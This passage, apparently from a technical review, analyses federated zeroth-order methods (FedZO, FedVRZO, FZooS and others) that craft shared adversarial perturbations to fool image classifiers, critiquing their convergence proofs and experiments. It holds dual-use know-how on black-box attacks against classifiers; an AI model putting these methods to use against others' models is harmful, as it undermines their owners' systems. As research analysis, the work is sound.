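The margin reaches zero at x = 0.833. The loss is lowest at this point, where it has a kink and its slope jumps from −0.267 to 0.333. Everywhere else the slope is at least 0.267 in size, so the squared gradient never drops below 0.07, however close the search comes to the minimum. A theorem that the squared gradient tends to zero therefore cannot hold for this loss.

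This is typical of a successful attack, which leaves many photographs right at the border. Averaging over thousands of photographs makes the problem milder, because their kinks are in different places and each one is small in the joint loss, which may then look almost smooth. But Fang and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth for every image separately, and the attack loss in their experiment is not.

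### Averaging directions instead of end points

Dang and Li drop the smoothness assumption, so the loss can have kinks. They require only that the loss on each image be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving the perturbation by one unit changes the loss by at most a constant G. *Zeroth-Order Federated Methods for Stochastic MPECs and Nondifferentiable Nonconvex Hierarchical Optimization* (2023) had already used the same idea in a federated method, so Dang and Li's method is new mainly in how the server combines the clients' work.

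For a loss with kinks, they replace the ordinary gradient with Clarke's generalised gradient, which at a kink includes all the slopes between those on either side. In the example it runs from −0.267 to 0.333, which includes zero, so the best perturbation now counts as stationary. Their guarantee is slightly weaker. It concerns the loss averaged over a ball of radius μ, and a point counts as stationary if some weighted average of the slopes within a distance μ of it is zero.

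When a client's step takes the perturbation outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, the client projects it back to the nearest permitted point. If the server then averages the clients' end points, as in FedZO, these projections can distort the average. Suppose the current value is 0.9, one client's step is +0.5 and another's is −0.3. The first client ends at 1.0 instead of 1.4 and the second at 0.6, so the average falls to 0.8 even though the clients' average step was +0.1.

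In Dang and Li's method, each client makes H gradient estimates along its own path and uploads their average. The server averages these directions, takes one step and projects once. In the example, the server would step from 0.9 to 1.0.

As long as no value reaches the edge of the range, uploading directions is nearly the same as uploading end points, because a FedZO client's displacement is its average direction multiplied by −ηH. But uploading directions lets the server choose its own step size. Clients can then take very short local steps, which keeps drift low, while the server still moves a useful distance. In Dang and Li's experiments the server's step is 0.01, whereas three local steps of 0.001 would add up to 0.003.

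They prove that the expected squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for FedZO. At the edge of the permitted range, they count only the part of the gradient that a projected step could follow. The rate is faster because they take more samples. For a long run, their number of samples per estimate grows with the planned number of rounds, while FedZO's rate assumes a fixed number.

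The proof offers little support for using local updates to save communication. Apart from constants, the required number of rounds does not depend on the number of local updates, H, and using more than one adds a drift term. Additional local estimates only allow each one to use fewer samples. Heterogeneity enters only through the drift term, and the Lipschitz condition already limits it, so Dang and Li need no separate assumption about how much clients differ. They do need every client to participate in every round.

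### FedZOO and FedVRZO

Dang and Li combine this server step with two ways of sampling random directions. FedZOO, like FedZO, reuses its directions across a batch of images, while FedVRZO pairs each image with its own direction. For each estimate, a client computes P two-point differences, each of which requires two evaluations.

In FedVRZO, the factor that multiplies the squared sampling error is Cd/P, where C is about 40. FedZOO has to divide P between images and directions, and with the best division the factor is 2√(Cd/P), which falls only as P⁻¹ᐟ². This slower rate applies once P reaches Cd, or about 123,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. With fewer differences, FedZOO does best with a single image and P directions, and is then almost as good as FedVRZO.

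| Differences per estimate (P) | FedZOO, best division | FedVRZO |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 771 | 770 |
| 123,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 12.3 million | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Dang and Li's experiments use P = 160, far below the range where the two exponents apply. FedZOO also does not divide P between images and directions in the best way. It uses 32 images and 5 directions, which makes its factor about 24,600, or 32 times FedVRZO's. But the two methods reached nearly the same attack loss, so the factor is a poor guide to performance at this scale.

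The difference is larger in the total number of evaluations. To bring the expected length of the gradient down to ε with N equally weighted clients, FedVRZO needs on the order of NHdε⁻² + dε⁻⁴ evaluations and FedZOO needs NHdε⁻² + dε⁻⁶/(NH). When ε is small, halving it multiplies the number of evaluations by 16 for FedVRZO and by 64 for FedZOO. FedZO's theorem also implies dε⁻⁴, so FedVRZO matches FedZO's dependence on ε without assuming smoothness, though for the averaged loss and not the original one.

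These formulas understate the effect of image size because Dang and Li treat the smoothness constant of the averaged loss as fixed, although it equals √d × G/μ. If G stays the same, going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies this constant, and therefore the number of rounds, by seven. With their sampling rule, the dominant part of FedVRZO's query total then rises by a factor of 49 × 7², or about 2,400, instead of the factor of 49 in the formula. A smaller probing distance μ also requires more queries, since halving μ doubles the smoothness constant.

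Because of the same constant, the theorem does not cover Dang and Li's own experiment. The server's step may be at most μ/(√d × G), so with a step of 0.01 and μ = 0.01, G can be no more than 0.018. Raising every value of the perturbation from 0 to 1 on a mid-grey photograph increases the distortion from 0 to about 445 over a distance of 55, an average slope of 8. Real photographs are not uniformly grey, but this slope is more than 400 times the limit, so the condition is unlikely to hold for them either. Dang and Li correctly describe the falling loss in their experiment as consistent with their guarantees, but it does not follow from them.

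### New photographs

All these bounds concern the joint loss on the images used to make a perturbation, but an attacker or tester usually wants a perturbation that also works on other images. A perturbation generalises if it does about as well on those other images. In *Fine-Grained Theoretical Analysis of Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues gave what they describe as the first bound for FedZO on the gap between the two.

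The proofs use stability, which measures how far the final perturbation moves when one client's photograph is replaced with another from the same source and the algorithm is run again. If the perturbation moves by ε on average and the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the expected loss on new photographs differs from the loss on the old ones by at most Gε. A perturbation that depends little on any single photograph therefore cannot overfit the collection by much.

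If the clients contribute n photographs in total and the probing distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the gap after T rounds is at most of the order of G²√T log T / n. This bound falls as the clients contribute more photographs and rises with the number of rounds, because a longer search can overfit more to the images it uses.

For the 4,992 deer photographs and 1,000 rounds, √T log T / n is 0.044, which the bound multiplies by G². For a mid-grey photograph, the distortion alone has a slope of more than 10 at its steepest, so G² is above 100 and the bound on the gap is above 4. The classification part of FedZO's loss cannot exceed 1, so, ignoring constant factors, the bound allows a perturbation that fools the classifier on all 4,992 photographs but on no new ones.

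The algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse also differs from the one in the attack experiments. Their clients make all their estimates at the server's current perturbation, so there is one update per round and no drift. The learning rate falls as 1/t, where t is the round number. The number of random directions per estimate, b₂, is larger than the input dimension d, so on CIFAR-10 it exceeds 3,072, compared with 20 in FedZO's experiments. The bound covers new photographs only if they come from the same sources as the old ones, so a bound for deer does not apply to frogs or to a second classifier.

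Chen and colleagues also prove a version that drops the limit on steepness and allows occasional very large gradients. It adds the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum. The optimisation error is then of the order of T⁻² + μ², which doesn't depend on the image size d, but the result still requires b₂ to exceed d.

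### A flat loss does not mean a fooled classifier

Near-stationarity can occur before the attack has begun. At a perturbation of zero, the distortion has no slope, and the margin has almost none if the classifier is nearly certain. Carlini and Wagner measured a slope of about one millionth at the original image for a related loss, which gives a squared gradient of about 10⁻¹². A set of untouched, correctly labelled photographs could therefore satisfy almost any bound in these papers. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is implausible for a loss based on confidences for the same reason. If the loss at the start were 0.5 above its minimum, the fixed multiple in the condition could be no more than about two trillionths.

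Reaching the global minimum would not settle the matter either. Take the one-value photograph again, but with FedZO's distortion weight of c = 1. The loss is now

max(0.5 − 0.6x, 0) + x²

and its lowest value is 0.41, at x = 0.3. The gradient there is exactly zero, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds, and no other perturbation does better. The margin at that point is still 0.32, so the classifier labels the photograph correctly. Changing the label would take x = 0.833, where the distortion alone costs 0.69.

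## Experiments in which all clients attack the same classifier

An experiment on this attack should measure both the attack loss and the share of photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because the classifier can still label a photograph correctly when the loss is low. Fang and colleagues reported both for their deer photographs, and at one setting the competing methods ranked differently on the two measurements.

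### The deer photographs

Fang and colleagues took their classifier from Carlini's public code for attacking neural networks. The classifier is 82.3% accurate on test images but 99.8% accurate on the deer in its training set (4,992 of 5,000), which are the photographs the clients attacked. It was probably close to certain about most of them, which makes the loss nearly flat at the start. The clients still reduced the loss, so it must have had a usable slope for at least some of the photographs.

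Each client received a random number of photographs, about 499 on average with ten clients and about 100 with fifty. In one set of runs, all ten clients took part in every round and made 5, 10, 20 or 50 local updates between communications. The attack loss fell at all four settings and tended to fall faster per round with more local updates. Making 50 updates did no visible harm, although the convergence proof almost certainly does not cover that setting.

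Part of this speed-up follows from the set-up. The learning rate was 0.001 in every run, so a client making 50 updates per round covered ten times the nominal distance of a client making five, and sent ten times as many queries. Fang and colleagues do not report a run with five updates and a learning rate of 0.01. Such a run would have covered the same nominal distance per round as the run with 50 updates, so comparing the two would have shown whether the additional samples mattered or only the additional distance.

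Their comparison with DZOPA, the serverless method, comes closer to such a control. They let every agent exchange results with every other, gave DZOPA the same kind of averaged gradient estimate, and set its learning rate to 0.005. An agent therefore took one step of 0.005 between exchanges, while a FedZO client with five local updates took five steps of 0.001. The nominal distance is the same, but the errors in FedZO's five separate estimates partly cancel. If the batches were the same size, the random part of FedZO's movement was about 2.2 times smaller. FedZO reached a lower loss, but used five times as many queries between exchanges. This supports the claim that local updates save communication, but it does not show that FedZO lowers the loss more per query.

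FedZO also reached a lower loss than ZONE-S, an older method that uses a penalty to keep the clients' copies of the perturbation close together. Fang and colleagues list the settings they used for both comparison methods but not how they chose them, so better tuning could explain some of FedZO's advantage.

In another set of runs, the server picked 5, 10, 25 or all 50 clients in each round, and each chosen client made 20 local updates. The loss fell in all four cases, and it fell faster with more participants. This result is easier to interpret than the one for local updates, because the server averages the clients' displacements instead of adding them up. Additional clients therefore make the perturbation's movement in each round less random, but not larger. Random movement adds distortion without helping to fool the classifier, and going from 5 clients to 50 shrinks the random part by a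 factor of about 3.2.

Fang and colleagues also simulated radio transmission with 50 clients. On average, about 26 of them had a strong enough channel to take part in each round. The loss fell at all three noise levels tested.

### When loss and success rate disagree

With more than ten local updates per round, FedZO made the classifier err on a larger share of the photographs than either rival. With five updates, ZONE-S had a higher success rate than FedZO but also a higher attack loss. Fang and colleagues' explanation is that the ZONE-S perturbation distorted the photographs much more.

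Both outcomes can occur together because the loss adds distortion to the classification margin, as the invented figures below illustrate. In both rows, the photographs that the classifier still gets right have an average margin of 0.3.

| Perturbation | Success rate | Average margin term | Squared distortion | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fainter | 40% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Stronger | 70% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

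The stronger perturbation fools the classifier far more often but has nearly twice the loss. It changes a typical colour value by only 3.6 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 2.1 for the fainter one. Few people would notice either, so someone testing the classifier could reasonably prefer the stronger one despite its higher loss. The ranking also depends on c, the weight given to distortion. At c = 1, which Fang and colleagues used, the fainter perturbation has the lower loss. At c = 0.1, the stronger one would have the lower loss, at 0.15 compared with 0.20.

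Fang and colleagues call the distortion from ZONE-S large but give no figure for it, so it is unclear whether ZONE-S or FedZO produced the more useful attack at five local updates.

Removing distortion from the loss would not solve the problem, because the average margin does not determine the success rate either. When the scores are confidences, an average margin of 0.09 could mean that 91% of the photographs fool the classifier and the other 9% have a margin of 1, or that every photograph has a margin of 0.09 and none fools it.

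### Fixing the size of the perturbation

Success rates can be made comparable by giving every perturbation the same size. *Federated Learning on Riemannian Manifolds* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting the search to a sphere, the set of all perturbations with one chosen length. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The clients can change a perturbation's pattern but not its length, so they cannot lower the margin by distorting the photographs more.

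The attackers have to choose the perturbation's length in advance. If it is too small, no perturbation will fool the classifier, and if it is too large, people will see the change. Wang and colleagues do not state the length they used or report success rates at several lengths, which would show how faint a perturbation can be and still fool the classifier.

They had a different reason for the constraint, which was to keep the altered photograph on the manifold where natural images are thought to lie. This manifold is a curved surface of much lower dimension than the space of all possible images, and an ordinary perturbation can push a photograph off it. Restricting perturbations to a sphere does not prevent this, because it fixes only their size. The sphere contains every pattern of the chosen length, including plain static, and nearly all of these patterns look like noise laid over the photograph.

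A client's step usually takes the perturbation off the sphere, so the client projects it back to the nearest point on the sphere by rescaling it to the chosen length. This undoes the step's change in length but keeps its change in direction. For example, suppose the perturbation has two values and the chosen length is 5. If a step takes it from (3, 4) to (3, 6), which has length 6.71, the client multiplies both values by 5/6.71 to get (2.24, 4.47).

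The clients also project each probe before they query the classifier. With P for the projection, one difference gives

estimate = (d / μ) × [f(P(x + μv)) − f(x)] × v

Earlier zeroth-order methods for curved surfaces required v to lie in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at x. Wang and colleagues allow any direction, which saves a lot of computation on complicated surfaces. It saves little on a sphere, because a client can make any direction tangent by subtracting its component along x. Each difference in their estimate uses its own photograph and its own direction, as in Dang and Li's later FedVRZO.

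Each client keeps an unprojected running total of its steps, which it uploads to the server. It projects this total only to find the point for its next queries. The server averages the uploaded totals, and the clients project the result at the start of the next round. Like the server step in FedVRZO, this avoids averaging projected points. The server also moves √N times the average displacement, where N is the number of clients, or about 3.2 times for ten clients.

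FedZO has no remedy for client drift except a low learning rate, but Wang and colleagues correct for drift directly. At every local update, a client takes its gradient estimate, adds the average of all clients' estimates from the previous round and subtracts its own average from that round. In the earlier example, client one had a slope of 2 in the first value and client two had a slope of −1, so the joint slope was 0.5. Client one's correction is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and client two's is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the slopes have barely changed by the next round, both clients start it with a corrected slope of about 0.5 and move in the same direction, whereas without the correction they would move apart. The correction needs no extra upload, because each client can work out the average of all clients' estimates from the change in the perturbation that the server sends out. However, it carries the previous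 round's sampling errors into the next round.

Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining squared gradient that has two main parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. The second comes from sampling error and shrinks with more clients, local updates or differences per estimate, but not with more rounds. More clients and local updates don't improve the first part, although Wang and colleagues present it as if they do. Their theorem requires √N × H × η to stay below a fixed limit, so the learning rate η has to fall as the number of clients N or local updates H grows, which cancels the improvement. In this theory, additional clients and larger batches help by averaging out noise, as additional clients did in the deer experiment.

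Wang and colleagues tested their own attack using the set-up of Fang and colleagues, dividing correctly classified photographs among the clients without overlap. They write that each client "hosts a pre-trained model", which leaves some doubt about whether all clients had the same network, but the set-up they followed uses a single one. They varied the number of clients, the number of local updates and the batch size, and they describe performance as consistent across all these settings and in line with their theorem. The size of each effect is unclear because they quote no losses or success rates.

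They give more detail about a separate experiment, in which clients trained a compressed network to recognise handwritten digits. Raising the number of clients from 10 to 30 improved accuracy, and raising the batch size from 5 to 100 improved the gradient estimates. They attribute the second improvement to lower bias, but in their own analysis the limit on bias does not depend on batch size, so the larger batches more likely reduced random error. This experiment tests the algorithm on a training task, so it does not directly show how well the attack works.

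### All ten classes and unseen photographs

Dang and Li ran a broader test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.51% test accuracy. They computed a single perturbation for each of the ten classes, which had to work on all the photographs in that class. For each class, they divided the correctly classified training photographs at random among five clients. All five took part in each of the 300 rounds and made three gradient estimates per round. The server weighted each client by its number of photographs, so every photograph counted equally. Dang and Li averaged the results over five random seeds.

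The attack losses below are averages over the ten classes, measured on test photographs that the clients had not used in the search. They include only the margin between logits, not the distortion term.

| Method | Average margin at round 50 | Average margin at round 300 |
|---|---|---|
| FedZOO | 1.760 | 0.654 |
| FedVRZO | 1.846 | 0.639 |
| DZO-SVRG | 3.381 | 0.771 |
| FedZO | 7.461 | not quoted |
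| DZO-SGD | 12.958 | not quoted |

A margin of 12.958 between logits means that the classifier gives the true class more than 400,000 times the probability of the most likely wrong class. At a margin of 0.639, the ratio is only 1.9. All five methods started from a perturbation of zero, so their initial loss was the same. If DZO-SGD had made any progress by round 50, the average margin at the start was above 12.958, and FedVRZO reduced it by at least 95%.

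This is the best evidence so far that a shared perturbation can work on new photographs, at least those from the same collection and class. The theoretical bound on generalisation was too loose to guarantee this. Dang and Li do not report the loss on the clients' own photographs, so it cannot be compared with the loss on new ones.

They also report no success rate, and the average margin of 0.639 is consistent with a wide range of rates. The classifier might still be right about every photograph by a small margin. If the photographs it still gets right have an average margin of 2, they make up 32% of the total, and the attack succeeds on the other 68%. If their average margin is 5, the attack succeeds on 87%. The second case is plausible because many photographs probably started with margins above 10, and a few of those margins may have hardly changed.

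For the same reason, the final difference of 0.015 between FedVRZO and FedZOO means little. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs per class, and this classifier labels about 835 of them correctly. One photograph per class with a margin of 12.5 would account for the whole difference. FedZOO was also slightly ahead at round 50, so the order changed during the search.

The omission of distortion matters more. Fang and colleagues included distortion in their reported loss, which counted against ZONE-S. A loss that contains only the margin tends to favour methods that alter the photographs more. Dang and Li's clients did minimise distortion, with a weight of 1, but this restrains them only weakly when margins start near 13. A perturbation that cut the average margin from 13 to 0.64 would lower the total loss even if it changed a typical colour value by as much as 16 brightness steps. With a confidence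 margin, the limit would be below five steps. Dang and Li do not report the size of their perturbations, so their low margins do not show that the changes were hard to see.

Dang and Li also do not give the step sizes or numbers of local updates for the three older methods in their comparison, although all five methods used the same objective, photographs and limits on the perturbation. If FedZO kept its original learning rate and made three local updates, it would have moved only as far in 50 rounds as FedZOO did in 15, because its steps were smaller. A step that was too small could also explain why DZO-SGD still had an average margin near 13 at round 50.

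DZO-SVRG periodically makes a more accurate gradient estimate and uses it to correct later ones. Its average margin was nearly twice that of FedZOO at round 50 but only 18% higher at round 300, so the new methods' lead was mostly a faster start. A faster start is useful when communication is limited, but much of it may have come from larger steps rather than from how the server combines the clients' work.

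### How little the clients differed

Dang and Li split the photographs of a class at random. Fang and colleagues randomised only the number of deer each client received and did not sort the deer by any feature. In both experiments, the clients therefore had samples of the same kind of photograph and queried the same network, so their loss functions differed only by chance. With n photographs, a client's average gradient typically differs from the average for the whole class by about 1/√n of the spread among individual photographs. This fraction is about 1/22 for the deer with ten clients and 1/10 with fifty. It is about 1/32 for Dang and Li, whose clients had up to 1,000 photographs each.

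These differences are tiny compared with the errors in FedZO's estimates; the errors are about twelve times as long as the gradient. The clients were in effect making noisy measurements of almost the same slope, so it is unsurprising that more clients and more local updates helped and that 50 local updates caused no visible drift. A random split of deer photographs is unlikely to produce clients that disagree as strongly as the two in the drift example.

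Fang and colleagues did create strong heterogeneity in another experiment, in which clients trained a classifier for pictures of clothing. They sorted 60,000 training images by label, cut them into 100 blocks and gave each of 50 clients two blocks, so no client had more than four of the ten labels. FedZO's loss fell slightly more slowly than that of the gradient-based FedAvg, and FedZO with 20 local updates did about as well as FedAvg with five. This is encouraging, but the classifier was softmax regression, a model without hidden layers whose loss has no poor local minima. The attack loss on a deep network can have such minima, and they did not repeat the sorted split in the attack experiment.

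When clients have similar photographs, it is also hard to tell how much cooperation helped. A client with 499 deer photographs has a good sample of the deer in CIFAR-10, and with enough queries it might find nearly the same perturbation alone. None of the three papers compares the shared perturbation with one that a single client computed from its own photographs, or with one computed from all the photographs in one place. These comparisons would measure the benefit of cooperating and the effect of keeping the photographs apart. In the hospital example, the benefit would depend on the hospitals having different kinds of scans, and these experiments do not reproduce such differences.

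A harder test would keep the single classifier but give each client a different class, as the serverless experiments did with handwritten digits. The clients' aims could then conflict. A pattern that makes the classifier mistake deer for horses may work well for the client with deer, but on photographs of horses it pushes the classifier towards the correct answer. The drift correction of Wang and colleagues should be most useful here, but they tested it in a set-up modelled on the deer experiment and report no comparison with an attack that lacks it. Dang and Li had ten patterns from ten classes, so they could have got a first indication of how severe the conflict is by adding the deer pattern to their photographs of horses.

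## Experiments in which each client queries a different model

Shu and colleagues provide the main evidence on attacks in which each client queries its own model. They searched for one perturbation per image that would fool ten private networks jointly. Their algorithm, FZooS, predicts gradients from past queries and corrects each client's steps towards the common goal.

### Ten networks and fifteen images

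Shu and colleagues made the networks differ by picking a share P of a dataset's ten classes for each client and training that client's network only on images from those classes. At P = 0.7, one network might be trained without any images of ships and another without any of frogs. At P = 1, every network trains on all ten classes, and Shu and colleagues say the networks are then identical. That would also require the same starting weights and the same order of training images. If all ten networks were identical, one client could run the whole attack alone.

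On CIFAR-10, each network was an 18-layer ResNet18. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the networks were much smaller, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A search normally lasted 100 rounds, with ten local updates per round. The CIFAR-10 perturbations had 32 × 32 = 1,024 values, whereas FedZO's had 3,072, so each pixel presumably received the same change in all three colours.

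The 15 target images came from the test images that all ten networks labelled correctly. This condition is hard to meet when P is low, because a network trained without ships will almost never label an image "ship". Every target therefore has to belong to a class that all ten networks were trained on, and there is often no such class if each client's classes are drawn independently at random.

| P | Expected number of classes known to all ten networks | Chance of at least one |
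|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |

A run at P = 0.5 would therefore need many redraws or another way of assigning classes, and Shu and colleagues describe neither.

Lowering P also has effects besides making the networks disagree. A network that knows five classes can in practice give only four different wrong answers. It also learns from half as many images, and the eligible targets come from fewer classes. A difference in success between two values of P would therefore reflect these effects as well as heterogeneity.

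### What counts as a successful attack

Each client's loss is the margin between logits, with no cut-off at zero and no distortion term. The clients jointly minimise the average of their ten margins.

Shu and colleagues word the goal in three ways: to fool the majority of the networks, to fool every client's network, and to make the averaged output of the ten networks wrong. They use the averaged output to calculate the success rate. The earlier example with three models had a wrong averaged output although most models were right. The opposite can also happen, as with these two networks and a photograph of a deer:

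| | Deer | Horse | Frog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 3 | 0 | Horse |
| Network B | 2 | 0 | 3 | Frog |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Deer |

Both networks are wrong, but the averaged output is right, so the attack counts as a failure. By this measure, an attack can succeed only if the networks favor the same wrong class. That is harder when they were trained on different classes, since a network trained without images of frogs is unlikely to mistake a deer for one.

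The clients' loss also differs from all three goals. In the example, the average margin is −1, so the loss already suggests that the attack is working. Because the loss has no cut-off, one badly fooled network can outweigh nine that classify the image correctly. The number of networks fooled per image would be the most useful figure for organisations that want to know whether their models share a weakness, but Shu and colleagues do not report it.

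A successful attack also doesn't show that the change was hard to see. The paper describes the perturbation as small, but its description of the attack limits the perturbation's size only by scaling every input to a range from 0 to 1, and doesn't state how much brightness that range covers. The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each value's steps according to the recent size of its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each update therefore moves a value by roughly 0.01 at most, so the 1,000 local updates in a search could move it across the whole range several times.

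### Predicting gradients from past queries

Unlike a FedZO client, which discards its old queries after every update, an FZooS client keeps them and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown loss as a random smooth function and gives more probability to functions that fit the replies so far. A formula called the kernel sets the assumed correlation between the losses at two points. Shu and colleagues use exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 for identical points and 0.61 for points one unit apart.

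Because the model describes a smooth function, it also predicts the function's gradient:

predicted gradient at x = ∂k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the past replies, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past queries, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise in the replies. The term ∂k(x) describes how the kernel between x and each past query changes as x moves. They call the result a surrogate for the true gradient.

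Suppose the perturbation is a single number and a client has received noiseless losses of 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.3 at x = 1. If the model defaults to a loss of zero where it has no data, it predicts a slope of −0.224 at x = 0.5. This is close to the slope of −0.2 between the two points and requires no new query. At x = 3 the model predicts a slope of only −0.015. The true loss could be steep there, but the predicted slope is close to zero because the client has no data nearby.

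A second limitation is that the predicted gradient has no component in directions the client has never tried, because for this kernel it is a weighted sum of the differences between x and the past queries. Fifty queries can therefore reveal at most fifty of the gradient's 1,024 dimensions.

The clients therefore make additional queries. At each local update, a client generates 100 random points, changing each value by at most 0.01. It uses the Gaussian process to calculate how uncertain the gradient prediction is at each point, without querying the model, and then queries only the five most uncertain points. Including the query at its current position, each client makes about 60 queries per round.

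### Sharing the surrogates

To correct its steps, a client needs to know the gradients of the other clients' losses. But a Gaussian process depends on all its past data, so a client cannot send its Gaussian process without sending its queries and the replies.

Shu and colleagues avoid this problem with random Fourier features. Before the search, all clients receive the same 10,000 random waves. The values of these waves at a point x form a vector φ(x), and φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) approximates the kernel between x and x′. Each client can then compress its surrogate into one vector w of 10,000 numbers, and anyone who has w and knows the waves can compute the predicted gradient at any x as ∇φ(x)ᵀw.

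The server averages the clients' vectors and sends back the result. Since the prediction is proportional to w, the averaged vector gives the average of the clients' predicted gradients, which estimates the joint gradient.

This sharing requires more communication. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of this size, a FedZO client would upload 1,024 numbers per round and an FZooS client 11,024, so FZooS would send less data overall only if it finished in fewer than about one eleventh as many rounds. FZooS also needs a second exchange in each round, because clients must receive the new perturbation and query around it before they send their vectors. Shu and colleagues acknowledge the additional transmission and consider it acceptable on a fast connection.

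The vector w also reveals more than a displacement does. The server can use it to predict the loss itself, as φ(x)ᵀw, and so approximate how each private network responds near the points the client has queried. The server therefore gets much of the information in the raw replies, even though the client does not send them.

### One formula for four algorithms

At each local update, an FZooS client moves against the direction

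own surrogate(x) + γ × [global surrogate(x) − own surrogate from the last round(x)]

where x is the client's current position. The part in square brackets estimates how the joint gradient differs from the client's own, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to apply. If all surrogates were exact and γ were 1, the client's own gradient would cancel and every client would follow the joint gradient.

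Shu and colleagues put three other algorithms into the same form, using estimates from random directions in place of surrogates. FedZO sets γ to zero, so each client follows only its own gradient. Other researchers introduced FedProx and SCAFFOLD in 2020 to limit drift among clients with real gradients. FedProx pulls each client back towards the position where the round began. SCAFFOLD adds the clients' average gradient and subtracts the client's own, with γ = 1. Its Type I version measures both gradients at the start of the round, while Type II averages them over the previous round, as Wang and colleagues do in their attack on a sphere.

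The table compares the methods on the earlier drift example, in which the joint loss is lowest at x₁ = 0.5. Both clients again start at 1 and make ten local updates with a learning rate of 0.1. The table assumes exact gradients and γ = 1 for every method except FedZO.

| Method | Client one ends at | Client two ends at | Average | Average after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedZO | 0.107 | 2.000 | 1.054 | 1.12 |
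| FedProx | 0.352 | 1.651 | 1.002 | 1.01 |
| SCAFFOLD, Type I | 0.777 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.50 |
| FZooS with perfect surrogates | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.50 |

FedProx keeps the clients closer together but barely improves the point they converge to, because the term that pulls them together contains no information about the joint loss. SCAFFOLD eventually converges to the right point, but its correction stays fixed during each round, so the clients still drift apart as their gradients change. FZooS recalculates the correction at every new position, and with perfect surrogates the clients do not drift apart.

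### Heterogeneity and estimation error

Real estimates are far from perfect, so Shu and colleagues bound what they call the gradient disparity. This is the squared distance between a client's step direction and the joint gradient at the client's position, averaged over the clients.

For FedZO, the disparity arises because the client estimates its own gradient imperfectly and because that gradient differs from the joint one. More queries reduce only the first error. If G is an upper limit on the average squared difference between the clients' gradients and the joint gradient, the bound for FedZO contains 2G no matter how many queries the clients make.

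In the table, V is the estimation error that shrinks as clients try more random directions, and Λ² is an error that trying more directions does not remove in these bounds. D is the clients' average squared distance from the start of the round, and β is the smoothness constant.

| Method | Bound on the gradient disparity |
|---|---|
| FedZO | 4Λ² + 4V + 2G |
| FedProx | 6Λ² + 6V + 3G + 3γ²D |
| SCAFFOLD, Type I | 18Λ² + 18V + 6β²D |

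FedProx has a worse bound than FedZO in every term. SCAFFOLD removes G from the bound, but it combines three noisy estimates where FedZO uses one. Even when D is zero, its bound can be lower than FedZO's only if G exceeds 7(Λ² + V). The bound for Type II also has no G. The Type II correction averages estimates from a whole round, which reduces their error, but they come from positions that the client has since left.

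These are upper limits, so they do not prove that one method beats another, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If ten clients use fresh random directions for every estimate and the errors are equally large, a full Type I correction multiplies the squared estimation error of a client's step by 1.9. With 20 directions and 1,024 values, the squared error of one estimate is about 52 times the squared length of the gradient, so the correction adds a squared error of about 47 times that squared length. The heterogeneity that the correction removes cannot, on average, exceed the squared length of the clients' gradients. Some of the added error cancels at the server because the clients' corrections sum to zero, so SCAFFOLD can still help despite such poor estimates.

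Because of the same cancellation, FedZO performs better than its bound implies. Shu and colleagues derive a convergence result for FedZO with a permanent error of order G and say that it agrees with Fang and colleagues' theorem, but the two results differ on this error. When all clients take part, Fang and colleagues' theorem multiplies heterogeneity by the learning rate, so smaller steps reduce its effect, as they did in the drift example.

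### How much correction to apply

For FZooS, the bound is the error of the local surrogate plus

γ²A + 4(1 − γ)²G

where A measures the error in the correction. The best choice is γ = 4G/(4G + A), so a large correction helps when the clients differ a lot and their surrogates are accurate. Suppose that A is 16. If G is 36, the best γ is 0.9, and it lowers these two terms from 144 without correction to 14.4. If G is only 1, the best γ is 0.2. A full correction would then raise the terms from 4 to 16, whereas the best one lowers them to 3.2.

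In their experiments, Shu and colleagues used a simpler rule, γ = 1/t, where t counts the local updates in a round. The first step gets the full correction and the tenth gets a tenth of it, regardless of how much the clients differ. Weakening the correction makes sense because the shared surrogates describe the region where the last round ended. If Adam changes all 1,024 values by 0.01, the perturbation moves 0.32 units. Ten such steps in one direction cover 3.2 units, where the kernel has fallen to 0.006 and the old data provide almost no information about the new position.

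The theoretical case for FZooS depends on a factor ρ, the worst ratio by which new data reduce a surrogate's uncertainty. If ρ is below 1, the surrogate's errors shrink exponentially, whereas V shrinks only in proportion to the number of random directions. Shu and colleagues consider ρ < 1 likely, but with their kernel and definition it cannot hold in this attack. They measure uncertainty in the least certain direction, and the client learns about at most one direction of the gradient at a given point from each query. With 1,024 values, some direction stays as uncertain as before until the client has made at least 1,024 queries, so the worst ratio is 1 and the bound does not shrink. The exponential rate therefore does not explain any success FZooS has, though the method may still work well, since a client can lower its objective without knowing the gradient in every direction.

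The convergence theorem assumes ρ < 1 and, for a non-convex loss, requires the learning rate to be at most 7/(100βH), where H is the number of local updates. If the learning rate is set to this maximum, making ten times as many local updates reduces it to a tenth and leaves the guaranteed number of rounds unchanged. More heterogeneity requires more rounds and more random features.

### Results on artificial losses

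Shu and colleagues first tested the algorithms on artificial quadratic losses with 300 values and five clients. They could change how much the clients differed without changing the average loss. Because only heterogeneity varied, this is a cleaner test of its effect than changing P.

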